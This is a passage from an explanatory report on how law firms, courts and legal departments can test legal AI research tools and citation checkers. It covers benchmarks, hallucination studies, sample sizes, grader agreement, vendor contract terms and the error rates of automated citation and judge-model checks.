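As Magesh and colleagues point out, most LegalBench tasks give the model the text it needs, such as a contract clause to classify or facts in which to spot a legal issue. The model does not have to find the governing law, check that it is still in force or cite it. The tasks are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

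Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came fourth on LegalBench with 87.4 percent but passed only 20.7 percent of the questions on Vals AI's Legal Research Bench. The two percentages measure different things, since Legal Research Bench requires every element of a long answer and LegalBench mostly sets short tasks. But the model also ranked much lower on the research test, where 66 models did better. A high LegalBench score is reasonable evidence that a model can analyse a clause it is given, but very weak evidence that it can find the right case and describe it accurately.

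## Testing a tool before adopting it

A law firm, court or legal department can test a tool on its own work before relying on it. Published scores rarely cover the version on sale or the buyer's field of law. In June, Law Gazette (2026) wrote that no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI exist because the material is confidential. This claim overlooks the Stanford and Vals studies, but it is fair for advice and drafting that never reach a court.

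### Deciding what counts as failure

The tester should first write down what people will use the tool for, who will check its answers and how much failure is tolerable. A firm that wants a starting list of cases, all of which a lawyer will read, can accept some irrelevant ones. A legal department that will rely on contract summaries without rereading every contract can tolerate far fewer errors. A court should be strict about a tool that summarises arguments for a judge, since no opponent reviews a draft ruling.

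The limit on errors should be a number set before anyone sees the results, such as "no more than 5 percent of answers may contain a false statement of law or a source that does not support it". A second limit should cap how often the tool refuses to answer. For drafting, failures have to include more than hallucinations. Law Gazette quotes a warning about clauses that are real and plausible but wrong for the matter in hand.

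### Choosing the questions

Testing requires two sets of questions. The first is a random sample of the questions that the organisation's lawyers asked over the past year, with client details removed, which gives an estimate of the failure rate in daily use. The second is a deliberately hard set that tests for particular weaknesses. Combining the results into a single percentage would hide both the daily failure rate and the tool's performance on the hard questions.

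Contracts may also require firms to remove client details. In trials sold jointly with the accounting firm PwC, Harvey forbids users from entering identifiable health data, which a personal injury firm's questions would often contain.

Magesh and colleagues wrote their hard questions in ways that a firm can copy:

- **Recent changes.** They searched news reports for appeals court rulings that had changed the law.
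- **Differences between courts.** They used Bloomberg Law articles about disagreements between federal circuits, and district court rules that depart from the national ones.
- **Later treatment of a case.** They asked how one Supreme Court decision had treated another and checked the answers against Shepard's data.
- **False premises.** They picked court documents at random, found a judge's short summary of a holding and asked for a case that held the opposite. One question asked for a Colorado case allowing people who represent themselves to recover attorney's fees.

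They also put an irrelevant dictionary definition in front of ten ordinary questions. Every tool hallucinated exactly as often as it did without the definition, so a firm with little time could skip this test.

Even a weak tool can score well on easy questions. Guha and colleagues describe a press release in which the legal AI company Paxton announced more than 94 percent accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another, and even simple programs that only check which words appear get almost every answer right.

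An average can also hide a serious weakness. Guha and colleagues describe a program that looked for collapsed lungs in X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, who were in the most danger because nobody had treated them yet. A legal tool could similarly do well overall but badly on law that has just changed. Testers need enough questions of each type to detect this. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 6 of the 11 Stanford questions about recent changes, but with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent.

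### Fixing the answers and the grading rules

Each question needs a dated reference answer with sources before anyone runs the test, because a grader who reads the tool's fluent answer first may be persuaded by it. The questions also need checking, since two that law firms supplied to Vals AI named the wrong jurisdiction. Vals AI reran one of them, but it discovered the error in the other after the vendors had withdrawn access and could not rerun it.

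Magesh and colleagues reworded 15 of their 202 questions after registering them, mostly to make clear that they meant federal courts. They listed each change and recalculated the results without those questions, which lowered Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33 to 31 percent and Lexis+ AI's from 17 to 16 percent. A firm should keep a similar log, because otherwise someone could improve a tool's score by quietly rewording or dropping questions.

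The grading rules should cover ambiguous cases in advance. Under the Stanford rules, an answer that makes one important statement without a source and cites an unsuitable source for another counts as misgrounded, the more serious of the two possible labels. The rules also count a document as support if it merely cites the right authority. A firm that prepares court papers may want a stricter rule for such documents, because its lawyers will need the authority itself.

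Graders also have to open the sources. Westlaw's tool generated a statement that the Supreme Court's decision in *Reid v. Fargo* does not refer to an earlier case, *Irvine v. The Hesper*. In fact, the court in *Reid* expressly relied on *The Hesper*, but a grader who saw only the answer would have no reason to mark it as false.

### Running the test

Graders who know which product wrote an answer may favour the one they already like. Someone who isn't grading should put the answers into a common format, remove product names and shuffle the answers. Vals AI removed links to the products' private databases but kept public links so that graders could check the sources. Graders can still recognise a product by its style, for instance if its answers are always twice as long as another's.

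Testers should ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. They should use the same version and settings that staff will use. Guha and colleagues recount that Google reported that its Gemini model had beaten GPT-4 on a general knowledge test, a result it got with an unusual prompting method. When researchers tested both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 did better.

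A tool can answer the same question differently each time, so one run is not enough. A tool that fails a question one time in five has an 80 percent chance of passing it once, but only a 51 percent chance of passing it three times in a row (0.8³). Vals AI submitted each question at least three times. The tester should decide beforehand how to count the runs. The average failure rate estimates how often an answer will fail, while the share of questions with at least one failed run shows how many questions the tool can fail.

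Test results should list refusals in their own column. Ask Practical Law AI did not hallucinate on any of the 20 Stanford questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, because it gave no usable answer to any of them. Readers can see this if failures are reported both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions answered. Technical faults should also have a separate column. In the Vals study, these faults left Counsel Stack without a response to four questions and Midpage without a response to three.

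Partial credit can make it hard to tell an answer from a refusal. One Vals question asked for the limits on donations to political committees. ChatGPT suggested looking at the Federal Election Commission's website and still received half a point on average, for what Vals AI calls "unknown reasons".

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a tool gives n answers in a test and none of them fail. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n. A tool that fails on 1 percent of answers has about a 4.9 percent chance of giving 300 answers without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰), so a test needs about 300 answers, all without failure, to support the claim that the failure rate is under 1 percent.

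The table gives the upper bound on the true failure rate for tests of different sizes.

| Questions | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

This test is hard to pass even for a good tool. A tool that fails on 1 answer in 200, half the 1 percent limit, has only a 22 percent chance of answering 300 questions without a failure. A tester who wants to allow one failure and still support "under 1 percent" needs 473 questions.

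It takes far fewer questions to reject a bad tool than to show that a tool is reliable. A tool that fails on 17 percent of answers has only about a 2 percent chance of answering 20 questions without a failure, so a small firm can rule out a poor product in a day or two. Passing such a short test proves little, because 20 clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

When there are more than a few failures, the usual approximation for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of questions. For Lexis+ AI's 17 percent hallucination rate on 202 questions, the margin is about 5 percentage points, which gives a range of 12 to 22 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

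Comparisons between tools need similar care. Suppose tools A and B answer the same 100 questions, and A fails 12 while B fails 18. If they both fail eight of the same questions, four are failed only by A and ten only by B. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time, so the result is a weak reason to prefer A.

These calculations assume that the questions are drawn independently from the same body of work. Claims within one answer are not independent, because a single bad search result can make several of them false, as the clustered failures in the Luxembourg study suggest.

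To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ runs from 0, when the claims are unrelated, to 1, when they all pass or fail together. Suppose a tester checks five claims in each of 60 answers and finds no failures among the 300 claims. If ρ is 0.3, those claims carry about as much information as 136 independent ones, and the upper bound on the claim-level failure rate is about 2.2 percent instead of 1 percent. Similarly, running 100 questions three times does not produce 300 independent answers.

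### Checking the graders

Two people should grade every answer separately, because legal grading takes judgement. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading, since two people who label answers at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the Stanford study, one of three people graded each answer. A fourth person then regraded 48 answers using only the written rules, without seeing the first labels or talking to the other graders. The labels matched on 41 answers (85.4 percent), and Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77. Those two figures imply that about 36.5 percent of the labels would have matched by chance. A kappa of 0.77 means the graders achieved 77 percent of the possible improvement over chance, or 48.9 of 63.5 percentage points.

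Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a tool rarely fails. If two graders each pass 90 percent of answers, they would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so an actual agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of only 0.44.

The Stanford graders disagreed on 14.6 percent of the sample, although researchers usually regard their kappa of 0.77 as substantial agreement. That share is nearly as large as the 17 percent of answers that Lexis+ AI hallucinated. Adding questions does not remove this kind of error. Grading this consistent can distinguish a 17 percent failure rate from a 33 percent one, but it cannot establish that a rate is below 1 percent unless someone resolves the disagreements.

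Vals AI averaged its graders' scores and sent every score of zero to a third person. A firm could have a senior lawyer settle each disagreement and recheck some answers that both graders passed, because both may have missed the same error. If checking the sources takes 20 minutes per answer, two graders will spend a total of 200 hours on 300 answers. A judge model would be cheaper, but the firm would first have to measure how often the model makes mistakes.

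### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one version of a tool. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the answers from Lexis+ AI changed during their study, which lasted only a few months. They could not tell whether the vendor had changed its own software or the underlying language model had changed. Other companies' models may power Thomson Reuters' AI features under its *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026), so a change can come from a supplier the customer has never dealt with.

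The Free Law Project, which runs the free case-law site CourtListener, requires a formal re-evaluation of its own AI systems at least once a year, and sooner after a major update, a change in a system's scope or a marked shift in the data it handles. Its *Artificial Intelligence Policies for Development of AI Systems* also requires staff to record the results in a model card, a standard description of a system and its limits. A law firm could apply the same rule to products it buys, and also retest them whenever the vendor changes the document collection.

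Retesting with the same questions shows whether something has broken, but it may overstate improvement if the questions have leaked. Some may already be public. Magesh and colleagues took 40 of theirs word for word from a bar exam course and LegalBench, both of which could have been in a model's training data. A buyer's private questions reach the vendor as soon as someone types them in. Thomson Reuters may use customers' prompts and outputs to evaluate its AI features, with automated safeguards to exclude sensitive material, but it promises not to train generative models on them without a separate agreement.

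A vendor can also fix the particular errors a test found without fixing their cause. Magesh and colleagues therefore hold back a random half of their questions for future tests, and a firm can do the same. If a new version improves on the old questions but not on the unused ones, the firm should not expect much improvement in daily use. Someone must also update the reference answers, because the law may have changed since the first test.

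### What vendors and the profession publish

Vendors publish benchmark results, but they choose which ones. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* advertises an average score of 79.5 percent, the highest "among all participating vendors". A buyer would need to know which vendors did not participate. Harvey's *Contract Intelligence* compares the company's own product with human lawyers at understanding contracts.

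Harvey has also released BigLaw Bench: Research, which it built with the data company Snorkel AI. Anderson (2026), in *Harvey AI Launches BigLaw Bench Research to Test Legal AI Limits*, reports that it consists of American case-law problems that leading general-purpose models cannot solve reliably, even with web search. Such problems are useful for finding weaknesses, but using them to compare those models with a legal product would be unfair, because the questions were chosen partly because those models failed them.

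Guha and colleagues explain why vendors' tests deserve caution even if every figure is accurate. A vendor can pick tasks that suit its product, report only averages, or try several versions and publish the best score. Guha and colleagues describe how some developers privately tested many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, and released only the best performers. Confidentiality can also prevent vendors from seeing how clients use their tools, so they may not know what a typical question looks like.

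Law firms know which questions they need a tool to answer, but they have little reason to share what they learn from testing, since knowing which tool works best gives them an advantage over competitors. Magesh and colleagues mention that the law firm Paul Weiss tested Harvey internally without publishing any figures.

In the UK, the Legal IT Innovators Group (Litig) started a benchmarking initiative in July 2024. Legal IT Insider's *Litig unveils AI Transparency Charter to promote responsible AI adoption* reports that about 300 organisations, including law firms, suppliers, universities and regulators, belong to the wider group that gave feedback. In October 2025, Litig launched a charter whose signatories promise to back their performance claims with test data and methods. It also published a glossary, a framework for describing uses of AI and a template called the Transparency Statement.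 Litig says the template is for suppliers to disclose a product's underlying models, intended use, performance, limitations and testing methods.

None of these is a test result, and the charter is voluntary. John Craske of the law firm CMS, who founded the initiative, told Legal IT Insider that the initiative lacked the resources to monitor or audit compliance. He hoped that suppliers would at least give completed statements to prospective customers. Litig's register lists only four signatories: TrialView, Harvey, unwildered and Jylo. LegalTechTalk's *Verifi joins Litig AI Transparency Charter* reports a fifth. Buyers can therefore best use the charter as grounds for asking a signatory for its completed statement.

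Others have proposed independent testing. Steven Lerner of Law360 Pulse reports that four law librarians from Harvard, Ohio State and the University of Oklahoma proposed in 2024 to test legal AI platforms on research tasks. Guha and colleagues point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested facial recognition software since 1994 and keeps its test data private so that vendors cannot prepare for it. A legal equivalent would need a great deal of money and expertise. As a cheaper option, they suggest a consortium in which law firms would supply money and graders and academics would set the procedure. Its members might insist on keeping the results private for a while so that other firms could not benefit without contributing.

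### What to ask for in the contract

A buyer has the most bargaining power before signing. Litig's *Legal IT AI Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2024) suggests asking how the vendor ensures accurate outputs and what liability and insurance it has for inaccurate ones. A buyer who intends to test the tool should also ask for:

- the vendor's own test results, with the source of the questions, the grading rules, the refusal rate, and the version and date tested;
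- access for a trial, with written permission to automate it and share the results;
- notice before the model, search system or document collection changes, with time to retest;
- logs that record the version used for each answer and the passages the model received;
- a warranty tied to a measurable level of performance.

Vendors' standard terms can restrict testing. Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) prohibits automated scraping of the tool's output, and the PwC trial terms contain the same ban. Pasting in questions by hand does not seem to break this rule, but a script that submits 300 questions and collects the answers might. Magesh and colleagues report that LexisNexis's terms also prohibited automated access, which is one reason they tested only 202 questions. Neither Thomson Reuters' AI terms nor its *AI Usage Policy* (2026) mentions benchmarking, but a customer's general terms also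 apply and may restrict it.

Harvey promises at least 15 days' notice of most material changes to its terms, but that promise does not cover changes to its models. Trials fall under Harvey's *Evaluation Terms of Service*, and most changes to those terms take effect as soon as Harvey posts them. Harvey can also materially alter or withdraw preview features, which come without warranties under its *Service Terms*. A firm that relies on those features in a trial may end up with a different product from the one it tested.

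Harvey warrants that its service will match its specifications in all material respects, but not that it will be free of errors. If the specifications contain no accuracy figure, a customer will struggle to show that a wrong answer breaches the warranty. A buyer who wants an enforceable standard should have a maximum failure rate and the test for measuring it written into the specifications. Harvey also generally caps its total liability at $250,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits.

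## What automatic checks can catch

Software can check the citations in a finished document, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. It is good at checking whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation appears in it. It is less reliable at checking whether the case is still good law, and worst at judging whether the case supports the sentence that cites it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 set-ups of leading language models on the last task. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of citations to unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions where the case was right and the page was wrong.

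### Looking up a citation

An American case citation gives a volume, a series of printed reports and a page, so software can look it up much as a library looks up a shelf mark. The Free Law Project's lookup works in four steps:

1. A program called Eyecite finds every piece of text that has the form of a case citation.
2. It puts each one into standard form, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644".
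3. The software searches for that volume, series and page among the citations in CourtListener.
4. It returns the matching case or a code for what went wrong.

Lissner (2024) announced the citation lookup service in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, when its database held nearly ten million citations. The database now holds more than 18 million. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the service returns codes that distinguish a citation with no match from one to a series that doesn't exist, such as "33 Umbrella 422". The codes also show when a citation fits several cases, such as "1 H. 150", which could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. The service looks up at most 250 citations per request and marks the rest as unchecked, so a very long brief needs several requests.

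That version is for programmers. CourtListener's website has a simpler one, but it looks up only the first citation in the text a user pastes in (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The Free Law Project also offers a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener while they work. The connector should prevent some invented cases, but it does not check the finished text.

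A match shows only that a real case has the cited volume and page numbers. The false citation of *Jones v. Hamilton County* in *Whiting* would have produced a match, because its numbers belong to another real case. A checker therefore has to compare names too, but the same name can take several forms. LawNext's review, *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), describes a real case that the tool marked as invalid. One version of the name had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the other had "United States Department of Justice", and the tool scored them as 71.7 percent similar. The reviewer preferred a few false alarms to a missed fake.

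A case may be real even if a database search doesn't find it. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested AI systems on legal briefs that included 132 correct citations with no match in the CourtListener database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as false, apparently because it treated a missing match as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 searched elsewhere more often and flagged 25 percent. The problem is smaller in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001.

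The Free Law Project's lookup does not cover statutes, law journals or short references such as "id." (the source just cited). Checking a statute takes more than finding its number. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) counts a Chinese statute as accurate only if its name, number and wording all match a reference text. Even after special training, the researchers' model passed this test for only 38 percent of the statutes it cited, though it did far better than GPT-4o. They also used the test to choose training examples, so the model's gains on it may overstate its general improvement.

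A lookup is easier when the source is a single known document. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes software that extracts the reasoning from a judgment and checks each legal reference in the result. The software searches the judgment for the same words, then the same official identifier, then the same number and year. Gaps in a database matter little here, because every genuine reference has to be in the judgment.

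### Matching a quotation

To check a quotation, software retrieves the cited opinion and removes differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and the style of quotation marks. It splits the quotation wherever the writer used dots or brackets to show a change. It then searches the opinion for each piece and, if the citation gives a page, checks that the words are on it.

A quotation check catches errors that a citation lookup misses. Verma gives the example of a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, with the right volume and page. The filing quoted the opinion as stating that "the duty to supervise is nondelegable", but those words are not in it. A quotation check would also have flagged the invented quotations that Hersh attributed to real cases in *Fletcher*.

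An exact search detects a single changed word, but it also raises false alarms when a scanned opinion contains misread letters. Accepting near matches can avoid these alarms, but it risks passing a false quotation. One altered quotation in *Who Checks the Citations?* keeps eight of the original's ten words and replaces "falls" with "resides" and "carve-outs" with "exclusions". If someone drops the word "not" from a 20-word quotation, 95 percent of the words remain. Showing the reader every difference is safer than reporting a similarity score.

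The most thorough AI system in that test, which used GPT-5, caught 95 percent of altered quotations but only 53 percent of wrong page references. Missing data explains much of the gap. About a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and for many cases only Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. According to LegalTech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), false support often comes from a dissent or a passage recounting the case's history rather than from the holding.

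### Reading citator flags

Software can look up each cited case in a citator and report any warning. The lookup is simple, but the warning is reliable only if the case was classified correctly, which editors do at the large research services. Shepard's, the LexisNexis citator, has five signals: red for a case that is no longer good law, orange for questioned validity, yellow for possible negative treatment, green for positive treatment and blue for significant analysis. KeyCite mainly uses red and yellow.

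Editors make mistakes too. *Is it a "Good" Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews Paul Hellyer's comparison of Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. Hellyer concluded that the results for a case with negative treatment "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using". Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments in his sample, and BCite more than two-thirds. Some of these were disagreements over labels, such as "criticized" where "not followed" was right. But the sample included only treatments that at least one service had marked as negative, so the study could not find any that all three missed.

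*Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a free citator that the Free Law Project is building with language models instead of paid editors. A tool called Eyecite finds each mention of an earlier case, and the software extracts the six sentences on either side. A language model then uses this passage, labeled as main opinion, concurrence or dissent, to classify whether the court overruled the earlier case.

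Gao tested this on about 1,000 Supreme Court opinions, of which 149 had been overruled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90 percent of the overruled cases with a good overall score. The published thresholds imply that between a fifth and a third of the cases it labeled overruled were still good law. Those models are now old, but the citator was still unfinished in November 2026. The project is testing it on a larger set of examples, with at least two volunteer lawyers reviewing every citation. Free Law Project (2025) added an "Ambiguous" label for cases on which the experts could not agree.

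Overruling is the easiest treatment to recognise. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, gave models the paragraphs in which 239 later decisions discussed an earlier case and asked for one of five labels, from "invalidated" to "neutral". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79 percent of the time, but always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65 percent. Gemini also missed 9 of the 30 treatments that invalidated a case, the ones a lawyer most needs to know about. A working citator would also have to find the right paragraphs, which the researchers had already done for the models.

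None of these methods would flag *Reynolds*, a valid case with a passage that describes overruled law. Filevine, a legal software company, sells a citator meant for this problem. The user highlights a passage, and the software looks for later opinions that cite the case or use similar reasoning. A language model then describes any conflict and rates how serious it is. The design is sensible, but this description comes from the company and does not include an error rate.

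### Judging whether a source supports a statement

Checking support means comparing meanings, which usually takes a language model. Most systems work in this order:

1. Split the text into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own.
2. Pair each claim with the passage cited for it, or search for a passage if there is no citation.
3. Have a model label the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, the last meaning that the passage does not settle the matter.
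4. Show the reader every claim that is not supported.

The model in the third step may be an entailment model, trained on many pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. It is fast and gives a probability for each label. The third step can instead use a judge model, which is a general language model given written instructions. It costs more to run but can handle longer passages and explain its answer.

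Mistakes can start when the software splits an answer into claims. Suppose it reduces the answer for the veteran who wants to appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs to "an appeal is due in 30 days" and pairs that claim with the rule for ordinary civil cases. Even a perfect judge model will label the claim as supported. To catch the mistake, the claim has to include the fact that a federal agency is a party, and the passage has to include the 60-day exception. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, is designed to preserve such details by storing each citation with the claim it supports, the surrounding text and the source. It then checks whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it applies.

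A checker inside an AI tool often has access only to the documents that the tool retrieved. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (Al Mouatamid, Bonnin and Zahir, 2026) describes a system for French marine environmental law that includes such a checker, called a "groundedness grader". It checks groundedness only in the computer scientists' sense, so it cannot detect when the search has missed the governing article.

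Some checkers use no sources. Das and colleagues describe methods that ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. These methods are inexpensive to run, but they miss any error the model makes every time.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, developed a judge model for answers about contracts after asking four lawyers how they review such answers. The model labels each claim in an answer as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that the answer left out. In one example, about a contract's payment terms, it labeled two claims as correct and one as irrelevant, and added one missing point. The answer scored 2/3 for relevance, since two of its three true claims were relevant, and 2/3 for completeness, since it gave two of the three points it needed.

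The same example shows why a lawyer should read the labels as well as the score. The claim labeled "irrelevant" was that the order form may set different payment terms. If a customer's order form does set different terms, that exception is the answer to the question.

### How often judge models are right

Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, and replaced some with wrong ones. The models received the text of the cited page and the paragraph containing the citation, and had to answer whether the citation was "on point". In the hardest version, Verma changed only the page number, so the text came from the right case but usually dealt with another issue.

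| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Good citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Good citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 54% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 82% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 80% | 51% |

The models usually missed a wrong page number because the page and the sentence were about the same topic. A wrong page number may be a harmless slip, but in real misgrounded citations the source and the sentence are often about the same topic too. When Verma told the models to check that the cited page itself supported the sentence, they caught 7 to 36 percentage points more of the wrong pages but also flagged more good citations.

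Some of the models' answers that were counted as mistakes may have been correct, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the sentence and a judge's original citation can be wrong. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with Verma's labels 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs. Newer models may do better than those in the test.

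*Who Checks the Citations?* gave the models the larger task of finding errors in legal briefs themselves. The Princeton researchers identified over 1,000 court filings with false citations and defined five types of error based on what courts had described. They planted such errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and added AI-written statements of what cases had held. Most of the models ran as agents that could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions.

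For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent correctly flagged about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Without search tools, GPT-5 caught only 58 percent of the errors. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, flagged about 63 of every 100 errors and raised only about 20 false alarms. The GPT-5 agent would suit a law clerk who wants to miss as little as possible, while Claude Code would suit a lawyer with little time to follow up false alarms.

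Long documents would probably be harder to check. The excerpts contained a median of two citations, yet the GPT-5 agent reached its limit of 30 steps on almost 30 percent of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating the same search. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. The planted errors may also differ from errors in current filings, but the agent did find more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

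The evidence on judging whole answers is weaker. Enguehard and colleagues compared their judge model's relevance scores with lawyers' scores on about 1,000 contract questions. The correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was about twice the correlation for the best alternative, but the judge model matched the lawyers' grade on a five-grade scale only half the time. Correctness is even harder to test, because typically more than 90 percent of the answers were fully correct, so a judge that approved everything would look accurate.

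Enguehard and colleagues used one model to write the answers and another to judge them, since a model may rate its own answers too highly. But both were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may miss the same errors. A firm that uses a judge model should preferably choose one from a different developer than the model being checked.

### Checkers on the market

Many companies now sell citation checkers. *Fighting Hallucinations*, a 2026 ABA Journal column by Black, describes several, relying largely on their makers' claims. CaseRead is free and looks for invented cases in pasted text. BriefCatch's RealityCheck adds an AI analysis that is supposed to find misquotations, wrong holdings and subtler distortions of real cases. Clearbrief checks citations inside Microsoft Word, and LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) presents the product's report as an audit trail for law firm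 partners, who may not know that a colleague used AI. Black, who works for a legal software company, gives prices for some of the products but no error rates.

Charlotin has used his database of court decisions to build a checker called PelAIkan. The database links to examples of PelAIkan's reports, and he offers demonstrations on request, but he gives no error rate. Filings in which courts caught errors help show what a checker must find, but not how often it would flag good citations or how well it would find errors that courts have overlooked.

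Large research services have an advantage over free tools because they own the opinions, page numbers and citator records that those tools lack. *No Surprises* (Wellen, 2025) promotes LexisNexis's assistant Protégé as a product that "reduces hallucinations and strengthens citation integrity". That claim is more modest than the company's earlier "hallucination-free" promise, but a buyer still needs to know how large the improvement is. A firm can find out by planting known errors in an old brief, then counting how many the checker finds and how many good citations it flags by mistake.

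### Citations attached after the fact

Some systems write a sentence first and then search for a source to cite. The source may fully support the sentence without having influenced it. A tester can detect this by changing the source and running the question again. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the model's training or from another document.

This makes no difference to a court, because a judge wants to know whether the authority supports the statement, not how the writer arrived at it. Lawyers also often remember a rule first and then look for a case to cite.

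A search for text that agrees with a sentence tends to find it, even when most of the law points the other way, so it matters to a lawyer deciding how far to trust the rest of the answer whether the citations were found this way. A model that remembers the overruled undue-burden test could easily find a real opinion that states it. The citation also doesn't show why the model chose that rule or left out an exception. If the software removes citations that fail its checks, as Magesh and colleagues suspected of Westlaw's tool, it should also delete or flag the sentences they were attached to.

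### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 claims, of which 2 percent, or 20, are bad. It catches 90 percent of the bad claims, which is 18, and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 good claims, which is 49. The reader gets 67 flags, and only 27 percent of them point to real errors.

The table compares this hypothetical checker with three of Verma's models, assuming the models' results for wrong pages in briefs would hold for the same 1,000 claims.

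| Checker | Bad claims caught | Bad claims missed | False alarms | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 9 | 53 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 3 | 117 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 4 | 498 | 3% |

The share of flags that are real errors depends heavily on how common errors are. About a quarter of the citations in *Who Checks the Citations?* contained an error. At that rate, about 85 percent of the hypothetical checker's flags would be correct. A vendor that tests its product on documents full of mistakes can therefore report a higher share of correct flags than any careful law firm would see.

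At ten minutes each, the 49 false alarms in the example would take about eight hours to review. False alarms also lead people to ignore the checker. A lawyer who has found the first ten flags mistaken may not look closely at the eleventh.

The checker is still useful. Only 2 of the 933 claims it did not flag are bad, or about 0.2 percent, compared with 2 percent before the check. That rate may be low enough for a large internal review. For a court filing, the lawyer has to read every source anyway, so the flags are most useful for deciding which to read first.

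### Methods with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a checker's uncertain scores into a guarantee such as "at most 10 percent of answers will contain a false claim". It does this by deleting doubtful claims.

The tester first collects n past answers, and lawyers mark every claim in them as true or false. The checker gives each claim a score for how well supported it seems. For each answer, the tester writes down the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if there was none. The tester then sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest and picks a cut-off at this position, rounded up:

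position = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

Here α is the share of answers that may still contain a false claim. From then on, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

With 99 past answers and an α of 10 percent, the cut-off is the 90th number. If the new answer comes from the same source as the old ones, its highest false score is equally likely to land anywhere in a ranking of all 100. A false claim can survive only if that score is above the cut-off, and the chance of this is at most 10 percent. This holds even if the checker is poor, but a poor checker will force the software to delete many true claims. An α of 1 percent requires at least 99 past answers, because with fewer the software would have to delete everything.

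The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the old ones, and in legal work they often don't. A firm may take on a new field, a vendor may change the model, or a court may overrule a leading case. A guarantee based on answers from before *Dobbs* would not be valid for questions about abortion law after it. The lawyers' labels also have to be right, and the grading studies show that lawyers often disagree.

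Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average failure rate across all questions. If one question in ten was about recent changes and the rest were routine, a system could fail on 55 percent of the questions about recent changes and 5 percent of the routine ones and still meet an overall limit of 10 percent. The tester can set a separate cut-off for each type of question, but then needs enough marked answers of each type.

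Deleting claims can also do harm. Suppose the answer given to the veteran correctly states both the ordinary 30-day limit and the 60-day exception. If the exception scores just below the cut-off, the software removes it. Everything left in the answer is true, so the guarantee holds, but the veteran may conclude on day 40 that it is too late to appeal.

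## Checking a document by hand before relying on it

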